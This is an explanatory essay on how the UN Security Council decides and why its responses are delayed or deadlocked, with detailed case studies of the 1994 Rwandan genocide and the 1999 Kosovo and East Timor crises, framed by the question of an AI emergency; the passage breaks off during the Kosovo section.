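# Delay and Deadlock in the UN Security Council, from Rwanda to Ukraine, and What They Mean for an AI Emergency

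## How the Security Council reaches a decision

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states and holds primary responsibility, under the UN Charter of 1945, for international peace and security. It can order sanctions that all 193 UN members must apply, and it can permit states to use force where international law would otherwise forbid it. No other body has both powers over every state. When a war breaks out, or a massacre, or an epidemic that governments cannot contain, much may therefore depend on how soon lawful collective action can start. In past crises it has started within days, after longer delays, or not at all. This timing matters for artificial intelligence too, because a dangerous situation involving an advanced AI system might unfold within weeks.

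### Nine votes and no veto

Five of the fifteen members (the P5) are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten (the E10) for two-year terms.

Each member has one vote, and under Article 27 of the Charter a decision needs nine votes in favor. A substantive decision, meaning one about the crisis itself rather than the running of the meeting, also fails if any permanent member votes against it. This negative vote is called the veto, though the word does not appear in the Charter, according to *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019) by the research organization Security Council Report. On 4 June 2025 all ten elected members sponsored a draft resolution demanding a permanent ceasefire in Gaza. Fourteen members voted for it, but it failed because the United States voted against it,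 according to Global Issues' *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire in Gaza* (2025).

A permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to block it can abstain or stay away, and in practice the Council treats either as consent. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council when North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, so it was not there to veto a resolution two days later recommending that UN members help repel the attack.

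The great powers would not have joined the UN without the veto. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) traces the veto to the Yalta Conference of February 1945. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any Council member could block action, which led to gridlock, so confining that right to five states looked like an improvement. States also accepted that the major powers should be able to stop enforcement measures that might involve their own armed forces. When smaller countries objected at the San Francisco conference that drafted the Charter, US senator Tom Connally responded by tearing up his copy of the draft.

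By the end of 2025, permanent members had cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments. The Soviet Union and then Russia cast 155 of them, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 21 and France 18. The remaining two, on candidates for Secretary-General, were cast in private meetings, and the records do not show who cast them. France and the United Kingdom have not used their vetoes since December 1989. The other three permanent members have used theirs more often recently, casting 47 from 2015 to 2024, compared with 36 in the previous twenty-five years. Since April 2022, the General Assembly has normally met within ten working days of each veto to debate it, but it cannot overturn a veto.

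Article 27 limits the veto by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully under Chapter VI of the Charter. Members often observed this duty in the UN's first years, but the last to cite it as a reason for not voting was Argentina in 1960. Reviving it would do little for emergencies. The duty does not extend to Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and force, so a permanent member may lawfully veto coercive action against itself.

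Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but permanent members cannot veto them. Nine votes are enough to put a subject on the agenda, to invite someone to brief the Council, or to pass a deadlocked matter to the General Assembly under a procedure called Uniting for Peace. Members disagreed from the first meeting about which matters were procedural. The Soviet Union wanted the Council's rules to define them, while Western states preferred to decide case by case. According to *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, the manual by Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, the Council kept the word "Provisional" in the title of its rules to signal that it would return to the argument, and it never removed the word. In practice, agenda votes are now routine. Between 2014 and 2018 the Council held four on whether to discuss human rights in North Korea, and each time the meeting went ahead although China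 and Russia voted against it. A permanent member can therefore block the Council from acting on a crisis, but cannot prevent a discussion that nine members want.

### What the Council may order

Before taking coercive action, the Council must determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. All three findings give it the same powers, so the choice among them matters less than it may seem. The Council has found an act of aggression only four times. "Threat to the peace" is the loosest term, and the Council has gradually extended it from wars between states to civil wars, terrorism, pandemics and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Security Council Report calls the determination a political decision. No legal definition prevents the Council from treating a new kind of danger as a threat to the peace if it has the votes.

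Once the Council has made that finding, Article 41 lets it impose measures short of force. The Charter's examples include economic sanctions, breaking diplomatic relations and interrupting communications, but the list is open-ended. Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces. When the Council authorizes states to fight, it usually permits them to use "all necessary means". UN members must comply with the paragraphs of a resolution in which the Council "decides" something, but those in which it "calls upon" them to act are recommendations.

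The drafters of the Charter expected the Council to have troops at its disposal. Under Article 43, states were to sign agreements setting forces aside for it, and a Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, was to plan their use. The Council set up the committee in its first resolution, in 1946, but the five powers could not agree on what each should supply. The Soviet Union insisted on equal contributions, while the others wanted contributions that were comparable overall but could differ in kind. The Cold War left the committee almost defunct, and no state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement. The Council therefore depends on states to volunteer the means for military action. It either authorizes willing states to act or creates a UN force and asks governments for soldiers.

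States can use force in self-defence without a Council vote. Article 51 preserves the right of a state to defend itself, and of others to help it, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The defenders must report to the Council immediately. If they needed its permission, an invaded country would have to wait for nine votes, and the attacker or its ally might hold a veto. The right does not apply when a government massacres its own citizens or a virus spreads, because neither is an armed attack on another state. The law is unsettled on whether it covers attacks by armed groups that are not states, although governments increasingly claim that it does.

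### From a request to a vote

Article 28 requires the Council to be able to "function continuously", with every member represented at UN headquarters at all times. In principle, the Council can therefore take up a crisis without waiting for a session to open. A newer constraint is the UN's cash shortage, which *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* warns has restricted the funds for interpreters and meeting services and could limit when and how long the Council meets.

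A response begins with a request for a meeting. Any UN member can bring a dispute to the Council, and so can the Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff. The Council's president, a role that passes to a different member each month, calls the meeting. The rules provide for three days' notice of the agenda, but in urgent cases the agenda can go out with the notice of the meeting. Sievers and Daws, in *Which of the Council's Rules of Procedure have been implicitly modified*, report that even ordinary agendas now usually go out only the day before. This step can take only hours. Delays come from politics, because the president consults the other members first and may decline to call a meeting on which they disagree.

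A Council member, known as the "penholder" for the subject, then leads the drafting of a text. Any member may be a penholder, but by about 2010 France, the United Kingdom and the United States shared the role among themselves for most countries on the agenda. Security Council Report describes how the three would agree a draft, take it to China and Russia, and show it to the elected members only afterwards, often shortly before the vote. Elected members resented this, and in 2018 fifteen current and incoming elected members asked for a fairer division of the work. The custom had some logic as a way of saving time, since it showed early whether a veto was likely.

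The penholder first circulates a "zero draft" for other members to comment on. They comment by email, in person or, according to UN Geneva (2024), on WhatsApp. A penholder who already knows what to ask for can circulate a zero draft on the day of the crisis.

Negotiations have no fixed length and can delay a response by weeks. Diplomats in New York refer sensitive wording to their foreign ministries and wait for instructions, sometimes over a single word. In the talks on Gaza after October 2023, some members wanted to call for a "ceasefire" and others for a "cessation of hostilities". Wide support for a draft does not necessarily shorten the talks. UN News' *Journey of a Security Council resolution* recounts that 97 states co-sponsored one Gaza draft by the United Arab Emirates within 24 hours, but states outside the Council cannot vote on its resolutions.

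When a draft seems close to agreement, the penholder places it under a silence procedure, under which it counts as agreed unless a member objects before a deadline. An objection "breaks silence" and usually leads to more talks, although a resolution can still go to a vote without unanimous support. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024) sets out the Council's current working methods. In it, members agree to allow at least 24 hours for the silence procedure so that delegations can consult their capitals. Any member may ask for longer.

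The sponsor next has the draft put "in blue", a term that comes from the ink the UN once used to print texts that were ready for a vote. The working methods provide for another 24 hours between this step and the vote. Both periods apply only "whenever possible", and a sponsor who sees no prospect of agreement can put a text in blue at any time. On the morning of 10 April 2018, Russia circulated a draft about an alleged chemical attack in Syria, and the Council voted on it the same day. The draft failed. Members vote by a show of hands in a public meeting, which takes minutes.

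The Council can adopt a finished text in about two days if members observe both waiting periods, and in less than one if they waive them. It has acted nearly that fast, adopting resolution 502, on the Falkland Islands, on 3 April 1982, the day after Argentine troops landed. When a response takes months, the delay comes mainly from disagreement, or from the time before anyone asks for a text, rather than from procedure.

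The Council also issues statements, which are weaker than resolutions, and news reports that it has "responded" often refer to one of these. A presidential statement is a formal decision that the president reads out or issues at a public meeting, but the Council authorizes force and imposes sanctions by resolution. A press statement is not a decision. Members use press statements to react quickly, for example to condemn a terrorist attack, though agreeing on one can take weeks when the subject is divisive. Both kinds of statement require the agreement of all fifteen members, so an elected member, which cannot veto a resolution, can block either.

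### Timing a response

Response time is the number of days from the start of a crisis to some stated point, and the choice of that point can change the result enormously. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The Council condemned the invasion the same day, in resolution 660, and imposed sanctions four days later. It authorized "all necessary means" only in resolution 678, on 29 November, which was day 119. Each of these figures is a correct answer to the question of how fast the Council moved. It helps to divide the response into five stages:

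1. Recognizing the crisis: from the first events until governments or UN officials treat them as a danger to peace.
2. Getting it on the agenda: from then until the Council's first meeting on the subject.
3. Negotiating a text: from the first draft until a version goes in blue.
4. Voting: from a draft in blue to a result.
5. Putting the means in place: from the decision until troops arrive, ships sail or sanctions take hold.

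The stages can overlap, and a government may begin moving troops while its diplomats are still arguing over a draft. Only the fourth has a customary length, of about a day. The fifth is easy to overlook because it happens after the Council meeting has ended. For a new peacekeeping operation, the UN Security Council working methods encourage UN officials to call for contributors as widely as possible before the force is created. Officials have to ask for troops because governments never made any available under Article 43.

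A response can fail by delay or by deadlock. Delay means that the Council acts after the time when action would have had the most effect. Deadlock means that it cannot act because of a veto, the threat of one, or a lack of nine votes. A lack of votes gets less attention than the veto, but it can also defeat drafts proposed by permanent members. On 1 June 2018, only the United States voted for its own draft on Gaza.

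Delay and deadlock can look alike from outside for weeks. Security Council Report uses the term "pocket veto" for drafts that sponsors water down or never bring to a vote because a permanent member has threatened to block them, or because everyone assumes that it would. These drafts leave little written record and do not appear in the count of 320. Apparently slow negotiation may therefore be a deadlock that has not yet come to a vote. Earlier warning, a text drafted in advance or troops on standby can all shorten a delay, but they do not stop a permanent member that has decided to vote no. The other members cannot abolish the veto on their own either, because an amendment to the Charter takes force only when all five permanent members have ratified it.

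## Rwanda, 1994: a peacekeeping force cut during a genocide

No permanent member vetoed a resolution on Rwanda in 1994. The country was already on the Council's agenda, a UN force was in the capital when the killing began, and the Council condemned the violence the next day. Soldiers, militias and civilians killed about 800,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in roughly 100 days. On day 15 of the killing, the Council voted to withdraw nine-tenths of the UN force. It reversed itself on day 41 and approved more troops, but very few of them arrived before the genocide ended.

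The fullest record of these decisions is the United Nations' *Report of the independent inquiry* (1999) into its own conduct before and during the genocide. Ingvar Carlsson, a former prime minister of Sweden, chaired the inquiry. He explained at the United Nations' *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team* (1999) that its members had full access to the UN's archives but saw no national governments' papers. Their account of what governments wanted therefore rests on interviews and UN officials' notes.

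| Date in 1994 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | 0 | Attackers shoot down the president's plane; killings start within hours |
| 7 April | 1 | The Council condemns the violence in a presidential statement |
| 8 April | 2 | The first French aircraft land to evacuate foreigners |
| 21 April | 15 | Resolution 912 cuts the UN force to about 270 (unanimous) |
| 29 April | 23 | The Secretary-General asks the Council to reconsider |
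| 17 May | 41 | Resolution 918 raises the force to 5,500 |
| 22 June | 77 | Resolution 929 authorizes a French-led operation (10 in favor, 5 abstentions) |
| 18 July | 103 | Rebels control the whole country outside the French zone |
| 25 July | 110 | The UN force has 550 troops |

### A small force with a narrow mandate

In 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mostly of Tutsi exiles, invaded Rwanda from Uganda. It fought a government controlled by politicians from the Hutu majority. The two sides signed a peace agreement at Arusha, Tanzania, on 4 August 1993. They agreed to share power and asked for an international force to guarantee security throughout the country, track down arms caches and neutralize armed gangs.

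Rwandan negotiators assumed this force could arrive in about a month, although UN officials had told them it could not. The Council took 62 days to create the United Nations Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR), in resolution 872 of 5 October 1993. The mission finished deploying in Kigali, the capital, on 15 December.

The force was smaller than its planners wanted. A reconnaissance team under Brigadier-General Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian who then became the force's commander, estimated that the mission needed 4,500 troops. The Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, did not believe the Council would approve that many. American diplomats had suggested a symbolic presence of 100, and even France, which wanted a UN mission, thought 1,000 would be enough. The Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, asked for 2,548.

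The Council also narrowed the force's task. Boutros-Ghali had proposed that the force help recover illegal weapons, but the Council left this out. It asked UNAMIR only to "contribute to the security of the city of Kigali", inside a weapons-free area "established by the parties". The United States had proposed several of the amendments that weakened the text.

The troops were also badly equipped. UNAMIR received eight of the 22 armored personnel carriers it had requested, and only five of those could be driven. The Bangladeshi battalion, the largest contingent, arrived without basic supplies. In November Dallaire sent UN headquarters draft rules of engagement that would have let his troops use force to stop ethnic killings, but he never got a formal answer.

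A UN human rights investigator, Waly Bacre Ndiaye, visited Rwanda in April 1993 and found that killers were singling out Tutsi because of their ethnicity. He discussed whether the word genocide might apply in his report, which the UN published a week after the Arusha signing. Dallaire's planning team apparently did not know about the report. Dallaire later told the Carlsson inquiry that he would have reconsidered the size of the force if he had known about it.

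### The cable of 11 January

On 11 January 1994, 85 days before the genocide began, Dallaire cabled the Secretary-General's military adviser about an informant who was a senior trainer in the Interahamwe, the militia of the president's party. The informant described 1,700 trained men, scattered around Kigali in groups of 40. His superiors had ordered him to register every Tutsi in the city, and he suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his own men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. The militia also planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers, because it expected Belgium to respond by withdrawing its contingent, the best in the force. The informant offered to lead the UN to a cache of at least 135 weapons.

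Dallaire intended to act within 36 hours, although he admitted that the offer might be a trap. The UN's peacekeeping department, then headed by Kofi Annan, first told him to wait and later that day refused permission. It believed a raid would exceed the mandate in resolution 872, and above all it wanted to avoid "a course of action that might lead to the use of force". It instructed Dallaire and Jacques-Roger Booh Booh, the Secretary-General's envoy in Rwanda, to brief the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States and then take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana.

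Habyarimana denied knowing about the plan and promised to investigate, but UNAMIR never heard the result. The president of his party seemed unnerved by how much the UN knew, and reportedly ordered his people to distribute the weapons faster.

Nobody told the Security Council. The Carlsson inquiry accepted the refusal to authorize a raid, because the Council had deliberately weakened that part of the mandate. But it criticized the peacekeeping department for keeping the information from the Secretary-General and the Council, and for failing to press Habyarimana. It said that if the mandate did not allow UNAMIR to seize weapons, the Secretariat should have told the Council that this was dangerous and asked for a change. At the UN Security Council's *4127th Meeting* (2000), which discussed these findings, the Dutch ambassador, Peter van Walsum, argued that if the department wanted to protect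 the informant, telling fourteen ambassadors in New York would have been safer than telling Habyarimana. He did not count the ambassador of Rwanda, whose government had taken up an elected seat ten days before the cable.

The warning was less conclusive than it looks now. Han Sung-joo, a member of the inquiry, told reporters that the Secretariat could hardly have concluded from it that genocide was coming. That is a fair defence of the first reply, but a weaker one for the months that followed. On 2 February Booh Booh reported nightly grenade attacks and political and ethnic killings, and asked for permission to go after arms caches. On 14 February Belgium's foreign minister, Willy Claes, asked for a stronger mandate. On 23 February Dallaire wrote of death-squad target lists and thought any spark could be catastrophic.

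UN leaders pressed Habyarimana by threatening to leave. On 1 March Boutros-Ghali told his envoy that UNAMIR might withdraw within 15 days unless the parties formed the transitional government they had promised. The Council took the same approach on 5 April, when it renewed the mission for less than four months, made further support depend on political progress, and repeated its request for savings. The threat was flawed because Hutu extremists wanted the UN to leave, as the informant had said in January.

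### Fifteen days to a reduction

On the evening of 6 April, attackers whose identity remains disputed shot down Habyarimana's plane as it approached Kigali. The Presidential Guard set up a roadblock within an hour. The next morning soldiers murdered the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, and ten Belgian peacekeepers who had gone to protect her.

UNAMIR had about 2,500 people in the country, under orders to fire only in self-defence. Fighting cut its units off from one another, and most had enough drinking water for a day or two. On 8 April Dallaire and Booh Booh cabled New York that a "very well planned, organized, deliberate and conducted campaign of terror" was under way, including massacres of Tutsi. The peacekeeping department replied on 9 April that UNAMIR might have to withdraw.

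Belgium then decided to withdraw its troops, as the militia had expected. On 12 April Claes told Boutros-Ghali that they were leaving and that the whole mission should leave too. Belgium had no seat on the Council but lobbied its members hard, a campaign the inquiry found difficult to understand. Claes had himself described the massacres, and used them as an argument for leaving. By 19 April the Belgian battalion had gone and UNAMIR was down to 1,515 troops and 190 military observers.

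On 13 April, day 7, Nigeria presented a draft on behalf of the non-aligned members, a group of developing countries, to strengthen the force. The Secretariat, meanwhile, offered the Council a choice between keeping what remained of UNAMIR for three weeks and reducing it at once. Both options assumed a ceasefire, but there was none. On 15 April the United States said it would accept only a complete withdrawal, but it later accepted the small remnant that Britain and Russia preferred.

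Boutros-Ghali did not formally present reinforcement to the Council as an option until 20 April. His report listed three options: sending several thousand more troops with enforcement powers under Chapter VII, cutting the force to 270, or withdrawing completely. He made no recommendation, though his spokesman told the press that he favored reinforcement. The next day the Council unanimously passed Resolution 912, which cut the force. Nigeria and Rwanda both voted for it. Nigeria had explained that the non-aligned members preferred reinforcement but saw no political will for it.

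The Council deadlocked without a veto. Supporters of a stronger force saw no prospect of getting it approved and did not press for a vote. The inquiry's account mentions no veto threat, and the United States had little need to make one, since any large force would have depended on American money and aircraft.

The mission never shrank quite as far as the Council had decided. *Preventing Genocide*, a study by a US Army officer (Feil, 1998), reports that about 450 peacekeepers stayed and gave thousands of people in Kigali some protection. Carlsson told reporters that it would "always be difficult to explain" why the UN reduced its troops once the genocide had started and increased them only when it was over.

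### Twenty-six days to reverse the decision

On 29 April Boutros-Ghali estimated that 200,000 people had died. He asked the Council to reconsider its decision and to consider forceful action, either by the UN or by states it authorized. The members took another 18 days to decide. On 3 May his representative reported that no delegation supported enforcement. On 6 May the Council asked for contingency plans but said it did not expect firm recommendations.

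The Secretariat narrowed the request further before it reached the Council. UNAMIR's draft plan would have empowered the force to stop the killing of civilians. In the paper it gave the Council on 9 May, the Secretariat referred instead to ensuring "safe conditions" for displaced people, ruled out enforcement, and put the minimum workable force at 5,500 troops. The United States suggested protected zones along Rwanda's borders, which might need fewer troops, but Dallaire objected. On the last day of talks, American diplomats asked for a reference to the warring parties' consent and a delay in sending most of the troops. Resolution 918, adopted on 17 May, expanded UNAMIR to 5,500 troops and banned arms sales to Rwanda, but left the force a peacekeeping mission without power to impose order.

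The UN intervention in Somalia influenced these decisions. The Council had created UNAMIR within two days of the battle in Mogadishu on 3 and 4 October 1993, in which 18 American soldiers died. Pakistani peacekeepers had also died there that June. In the talks before resolution 912, Britain argued that Somalia had shown how quickly a mission could become dangerous. Similar caution among UN officials helps to explain their answer to Dallaire in January.

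On 3 May, twelve days after the Council had cut the force, Bill Clinton signed PDD-25, a presidential directive that set strict conditions for American support of UN peacekeeping. The directive is often used as shorthand for the change in American policy, but it can have affected only the talks in May and the search for troops. The American requests of those weeks, for consent, a clearer plan and evidence of available resources, closely matched its conditions. The thinking behind the directive was older, and American diplomats had been trimming UNAMIR since the previous autumn.

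The Council was also badly informed, partly because Boutros-Ghali was away from New York for much of the period and one adviser briefed the members for him. The officials who handled Rwanda daily were usually absent. Several elected members said they first came to understand the nature of the killing through non-governmental organizations.

The reports the Secretariat did pass on described a civil war. The RPF had indeed resumed its offensive, and Dallaire and Booh Booh spent the first days trying to arrange a truce. But the massacres took place largely behind government lines, where a ceasefire at the front would not have ended them. On 15 April the Council's president told the press that the "immediate priority" was a ceasefire and did not mention the massacres. Nigeria's ambassador complained on 28 April that members were discussing the truce and neglecting the massacres. The Carlsson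 inquiry called the preoccupation with a ceasefire a "costly error of judgment" and blamed the Secretariat, UNAMIR's leaders and the Council.

Governments avoided the word "genocide" for a related reason. States that have joined the Genocide Convention of 1948 undertake to prevent and punish the crime, so a government that used the word would face questions about what it planned to do. The RPF used the word in a letter to the Council on 13 April. On 30 April the Council adopted a statement that repeated the Convention's definition almost word for word but left out the term. Boutros-Ghali said "genocide" on American television on 4 May. On 8 June, day 63, the Council settled for "acts of genocide" in resolution 925 because China objected to "genocide" on its own.

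The government that took over after Habyarimana's death kept Rwanda's seat on the Security Council while its supporters carried out the massacres. Secretariat officials said they held back information because Rwanda's representative was listening. Rwanda's vote against the arms embargo did not stop the measure, but the government could, like any Council member, block a presidential statement, even one about the killings it was accused of.

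Bad information and a misleading picture of the war probably mattered most in the first two weeks, but they cannot explain what came later. On 29 April the Secretary-General wrote to the Council about massacres that had already killed an estimated 200,000 people, and the Council still took 18 days to agree on a mission that few governments then joined. This supports the inquiry's main finding, that the overriding failure was a lack of resources and of will to make the commitment.

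### An authorized force without troops

Resolution 918 authorized the UN to deploy 5,500 troops, which it did not have. Boutros-Ghali wrote to African heads of state, and Booh Booh toured the region asking for battalions. A few African governments were willing to send soldiers if someone else paid for and equipped them. On 18 June, a month after the vote, UNAMIR had 503 people, including 354 troops. On 25 July, 69 days after the vote, it had 550 troops, a tenth of its authorized strength. The full force arrived months later.

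Waiting for equipment delayed even those willing to help. The new battalions needed armored personnel carriers and looked to the United States for them. In The Foreign Service Journal (2019), an American diplomat recalls a late-May meeting in Washington at which senior officials discussed what color to paint the vehicles. This is a single recollection, but it fits the larger pattern of delay. By then nobody in the meeting opposed the mission, but the vehicles still were not in Rwanda.

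Governments moved much faster to evacuate their own citizens. French aircraft landed in Kigali in the early hours of 8 April, about a day and a half after the crash. Six hundred French soldiers were there by 9 April, and Belgian paratroopers followed on 10 April. Italian and American forces also took part in the evacuations. None of these governments waited for a resolution. The last French troops left on 14 April, having evacuated up to 1,361 people, including Habyarimana's widow.

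The UN also applied its rules more loosely when evacuating foreigners. On 9 April the peacekeeping department told Dallaire that he could go beyond his mandate if this was essential to the evacuation, but not join in combat. Two days later, the Belgian peacekeepers guarding a technical school in Kigali left after French troops had collected the foreigners inside. Some 2,000 Rwandans had taken refuge there, and militiamen were waiting at the gates. Many of the refugees died after the Belgians left.

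France's second operation was just as fast, this time with the Council's permission. On 20 June France and Senegal formally offered to lead a force under Chapter VII until UNAMIR was ready. The Council authorized it two days later in resolution 929, and Operation Turquoise began the same day. By early July it had 2,330 French and 32 Senegalese soldiers, more than four times what the UN had gathered for UNAMIR.

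The resolution passed with ten votes, one more than the minimum. Brazil, China, New Zealand, Nigeria and Pakistan abstained. France was poorly placed to lead a rescue because it had kept troops in Rwanda during the civil war until December 1993, and the RPF distrusted it. Dallaire had to send home 42 peacekeepers from Congo, Senegal and Togo because the RPF objected to African participation in the French operation. UNAMIR and Turquoise then worked in the same small country under different legal powers.

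The French troops set up a protected zone in the southwest. Feil credits them with saving thousands of people without losing a soldier. Others the inquiry interviewed were more doubtful. Most of the victims were already dead by 22 June. The RPF ended the genocide by winning the war. It took Kigali on 4 July and controlled everything outside the French zone by 18 July.

A lead country that had its own aircraft and had already decided to act could thus start within two days of asking. UNAMIR, which relied on governments to volunteer troops, had received almost none after two months. Both operations needed a Council vote, but voting took up little of the time. When the Council debated the inquiry's findings in April 2000, Namibia's representative regretted that governments still thought first of troop numbers and cost (United Nations, 2000).

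### What 5,000 troops could have done

During the genocide, Dallaire said that he could have prevented most of the killing with 5,000 troops and the right mandate. Two American senators passed this on to Clinton in a letter of 13 May 1994, quoted in the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict's *A Rwandan Retrospective* (1997). The commission, Georgetown University and the US Army asked a panel of senior officers to test the claim. Feil, who wrote up the results, concluded that a modern force of 5,000, drawn mainly from one country and sent between 7 and 21 April, "could have significantly altered the outcome".

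Dallaire's plan called for five infantry battalions with Chapter VII powers. Two would fly into Kigali and secure it, while specialist teams silenced the radio stations that were inciting the killers. A third would enter from Uganda and move down the eastern side of the country. The other two would then take the northwest and west, and the whole force would spread south. Some panelists thought this was too slow. They also doubted that soldiers could tell genocide from civil war on the ground, since even the killers had to check identity cards to find their victims. A force that stopped only the genocide would seem to be helping the RPF, and the RPF, which was winning, might not halt its advance. These panelists preferred to land all the troops at once and suppress all violence. Like Dallaire, they thought about 5,000 troops would be enough, but with more helicopters.

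Feil used an American airborne brigade as his model and estimated that it would need 90 to 100 flights by large transport aircraft. His case depends on the assumptions that the force would meet only scattered resistance and that the killing was still concentrated around Kigali, so that early action there could keep it from spreading. The evidence for the first is good but limited. Nobody seriously opposed the evacuation troops in April or the French in June. The panel generally agreed that after the last week of April an intervention would have needed massive force.

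The political scientist Alan Kuperman rejected the second assumption. In *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* (2001), he argued that the killing began almost at once across most of the country, and that intervention could have saved no more than a quarter of the Tutsi who died. He estimated that about 500,000 Tutsi died. This figure is lower than the inquiry's 800,000 partly because it leaves out Hutu victims, and partly because he estimated from the 1991 census that only 650,000 Tutsi lived in Rwanda. About 150,000 survived. By his estimate, about 250,000 were already dead by 21 April.

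Kuperman then estimated when an American president could have known of the genocide and how quickly troops could have arrived. Because early press reports described a civil war confined to Kigali, with violence that seemed to be fading, he dated the earliest possible order to intervene to about 20 April. He thought 5,000 troops were too few to police both the capital and the countryside, and proposed roughly 13,500 plus support units. The force and its equipment would weigh 26,550 tons, so the airlift alone would take 33 days at an optimistic 800 tons a day, and the whole force would be in place after about 40. The first units could have seized Kigali's airport within four days and controlled the city within two weeks, but the troops would not have stopped the large massacres in the countryside until some time between 15 and 25 May.

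| Kuperman's options, if ordered about 20 April | Tutsi lives saved | Share of the 500,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| About 13,500 troops plus support, whole country | 125,000 | 25% |
| 6,000 troops, only areas without fighting between armies | 100,000 | 20% |
| Air power alone | 75,000 | 15% |

These are estimates based on other estimates, and the figure for air power is little more than an assumption that it would have prevented half of the later deaths. Kuperman presented 125,000 lives saved as a limit on what intervention could do, but the figure is also a rough measure of how many people the Council gave up the chance to save on 21 April.

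Alison Des Forges, a historian and consultant to Human Rights Watch, disputed Kuperman's starting date. In *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda* (2000), she wrote that American officials knew by 8 April that extremists with a genocidal program had seized power and that soldiers were killing Tutsi both inside and outside the capital. A CIA study had predicted half a million deaths if fighting resumed. She also thought that Kuperman exaggerated how fast the killing had spread. Kuperman replied that the CIA's figure was the worst of three scenarios in a low-level paper. He pointed out that Des Forges's own book put the dead in the hundreds of thousands after two weeks, and that a newspaper article she published on 17 April had not raised the possibility of genocide.

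An earlier order helps Feil's case only a little. On Kuperman's timetable, if Clinton had given the order on 8 April, American troops would have taken control of Kigali around 22 April and moved into the countryside during the first half of May. That would have saved somewhat more people, but by Kuperman's account roughly two-thirds of the Tutsi victims were already dead by the end of April. A small force could have stopped most of the killing only if it had been much closer than the United States or had frightened the killers into stopping.

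Des Forges argued that both conditions held. About 1,000 French and Belgian soldiers reached Kigali in the first days, 250 US Marines waited across the border, and UNAMIR was already there. Belgian military records describe cases in which peacekeepers deterred attacks when they were allowed to use their weapons. Organizers twice called off attacks on hundreds of Tutsi at a Kigali hotel after angry telephone calls from foreign governments. Human Rights Watch's *Ignoring Genocide* likewise contends that foreign troops could have disabled the campaign across the country by breaking it at its center. The Carlsson inquiry came close to this view. It found that 2,500 peacekeepers should have been able to stop or at least contain the massacres, but that UNAMIR, as it actually was, could not.

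Kuperman replied that Hutu forces in the capital outnumbered the evacuation troops by five to one. He expected news of an intervention to speed up the killing, as the RPF's approach did in some places. But he also observed that the extremists generally avoided large massacres where foreigners were watching, because they feared provoking an intervention. Nobody can know how the extremists would have reacted to a determined force in the first week. Kuperman's calculations are persuasive for troops flown in from the United States, but much less so for soldiers already at the airport.

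On either account, the opportunity had passed well before the Council authorized 5,500 troops on 17 May. Kuperman found that only one proposal, reinforcing UNAMIR before the genocide began, had a good chance of averting it altogether. He had in mind about 3,500 additional well-equipped soldiers in Kigali, with authority to seize weapons. Belgium had been asking for a stronger mission since the start of the year, and Rwanda's cabinet, in which moderates still had a majority, would probably have consented. In his reply to Des Forges, Kuperman blamed the United States and Britain for quashing the attempt to strengthen the mission.

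## Kosovo and East Timor, 1999: bombing without authorization, and a force within days

Five years after Rwanda, the Council faced two crises in which a government's forces drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. The same fifteen states sat on the Council for both, and many of their diplomats had Rwanda in mind. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over Kosovo without the Council's authorization. The Council did authorize an Australian-led force for East Timor, and it landed 16 days after the crisis broke out.

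| | Kosovo | East Timor |
|---|---|---|
| Council finds a threat to peace | 23 September 1998 | 15 September 1999 |
| Outside military action begins | 24 March 1999 (bombing) | 20 September 1999 (landing) |
| Government accepts a foreign force | 3 June 1999 | 12 September 1999 |
| Council authorizes the force | 10 June 1999 | 15 September 1999 |
| Troops enter | 12 June 1999 | 20 September 1999 |

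In both cases the Council authorized troops within a week of the government's consent, and the troops arrived within days of the vote. Most of the delay came before that consent. Yugoslavia consented after ten weeks of bombing, and Indonesia after eight days of diplomatic and financial pressure.

### Kosovo: demands, then bombs

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, and most of its people were ethnic Albanians. Serbia and Montenegro together made up the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. In 1998 the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, sent troops and police against the Kosovo Liberation Army, a guerrilla movement fighting for independence. The troops and police drove many Albanian civilians from their villages.

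The Council took up Kosovo early, imposing an arms embargo in March 1998. On 23 September it adopted resolution 1199 under Chapter VII by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining. The resolution demanded a ceasefire from all sides, as the United Nations' *Security Council Demands All Parties End Hostilities and Maintain a Ceasefire* (1998) reports. The Council promised only that it would consider further measures if Yugoslavia disobeyed. In October Milošević, under threat of NATO air strikes, agreed to let in unarmed observers and surveillance flights. The Council endorsed these agreements in resolution 1203 on 24 October, with Russia and China abstaining. Russia told the other members that nothing in the resolution permitted the use of force.

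The truce broke down over the winter. At talks in Rambouillet, France, Western governments and Russia proposed wide autonomy for Kosovo, and the Western governments wanted NATO troops to guarantee it. The Kosovo Albanians signed in March 1999, but Yugoslavia refused. NATO expected Russia and China to veto any draft authorizing force, so its members never put one to a vote. The alliance began bombing on 24 March, five days after the talks collapsed.

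The Council met the same day at Russia's request. Kofi Annan, who had run UN peacekeeping during the Rwandan genocide, was now Secretary-General. In *Secretary-General Deeply Regrets Yugoslav Rejection of Political Settlement* (Annan, 1999), he accepted that force could sometimes be legitimate in the pursuit of peace, but said that the Council should be involved in any decision to use it.

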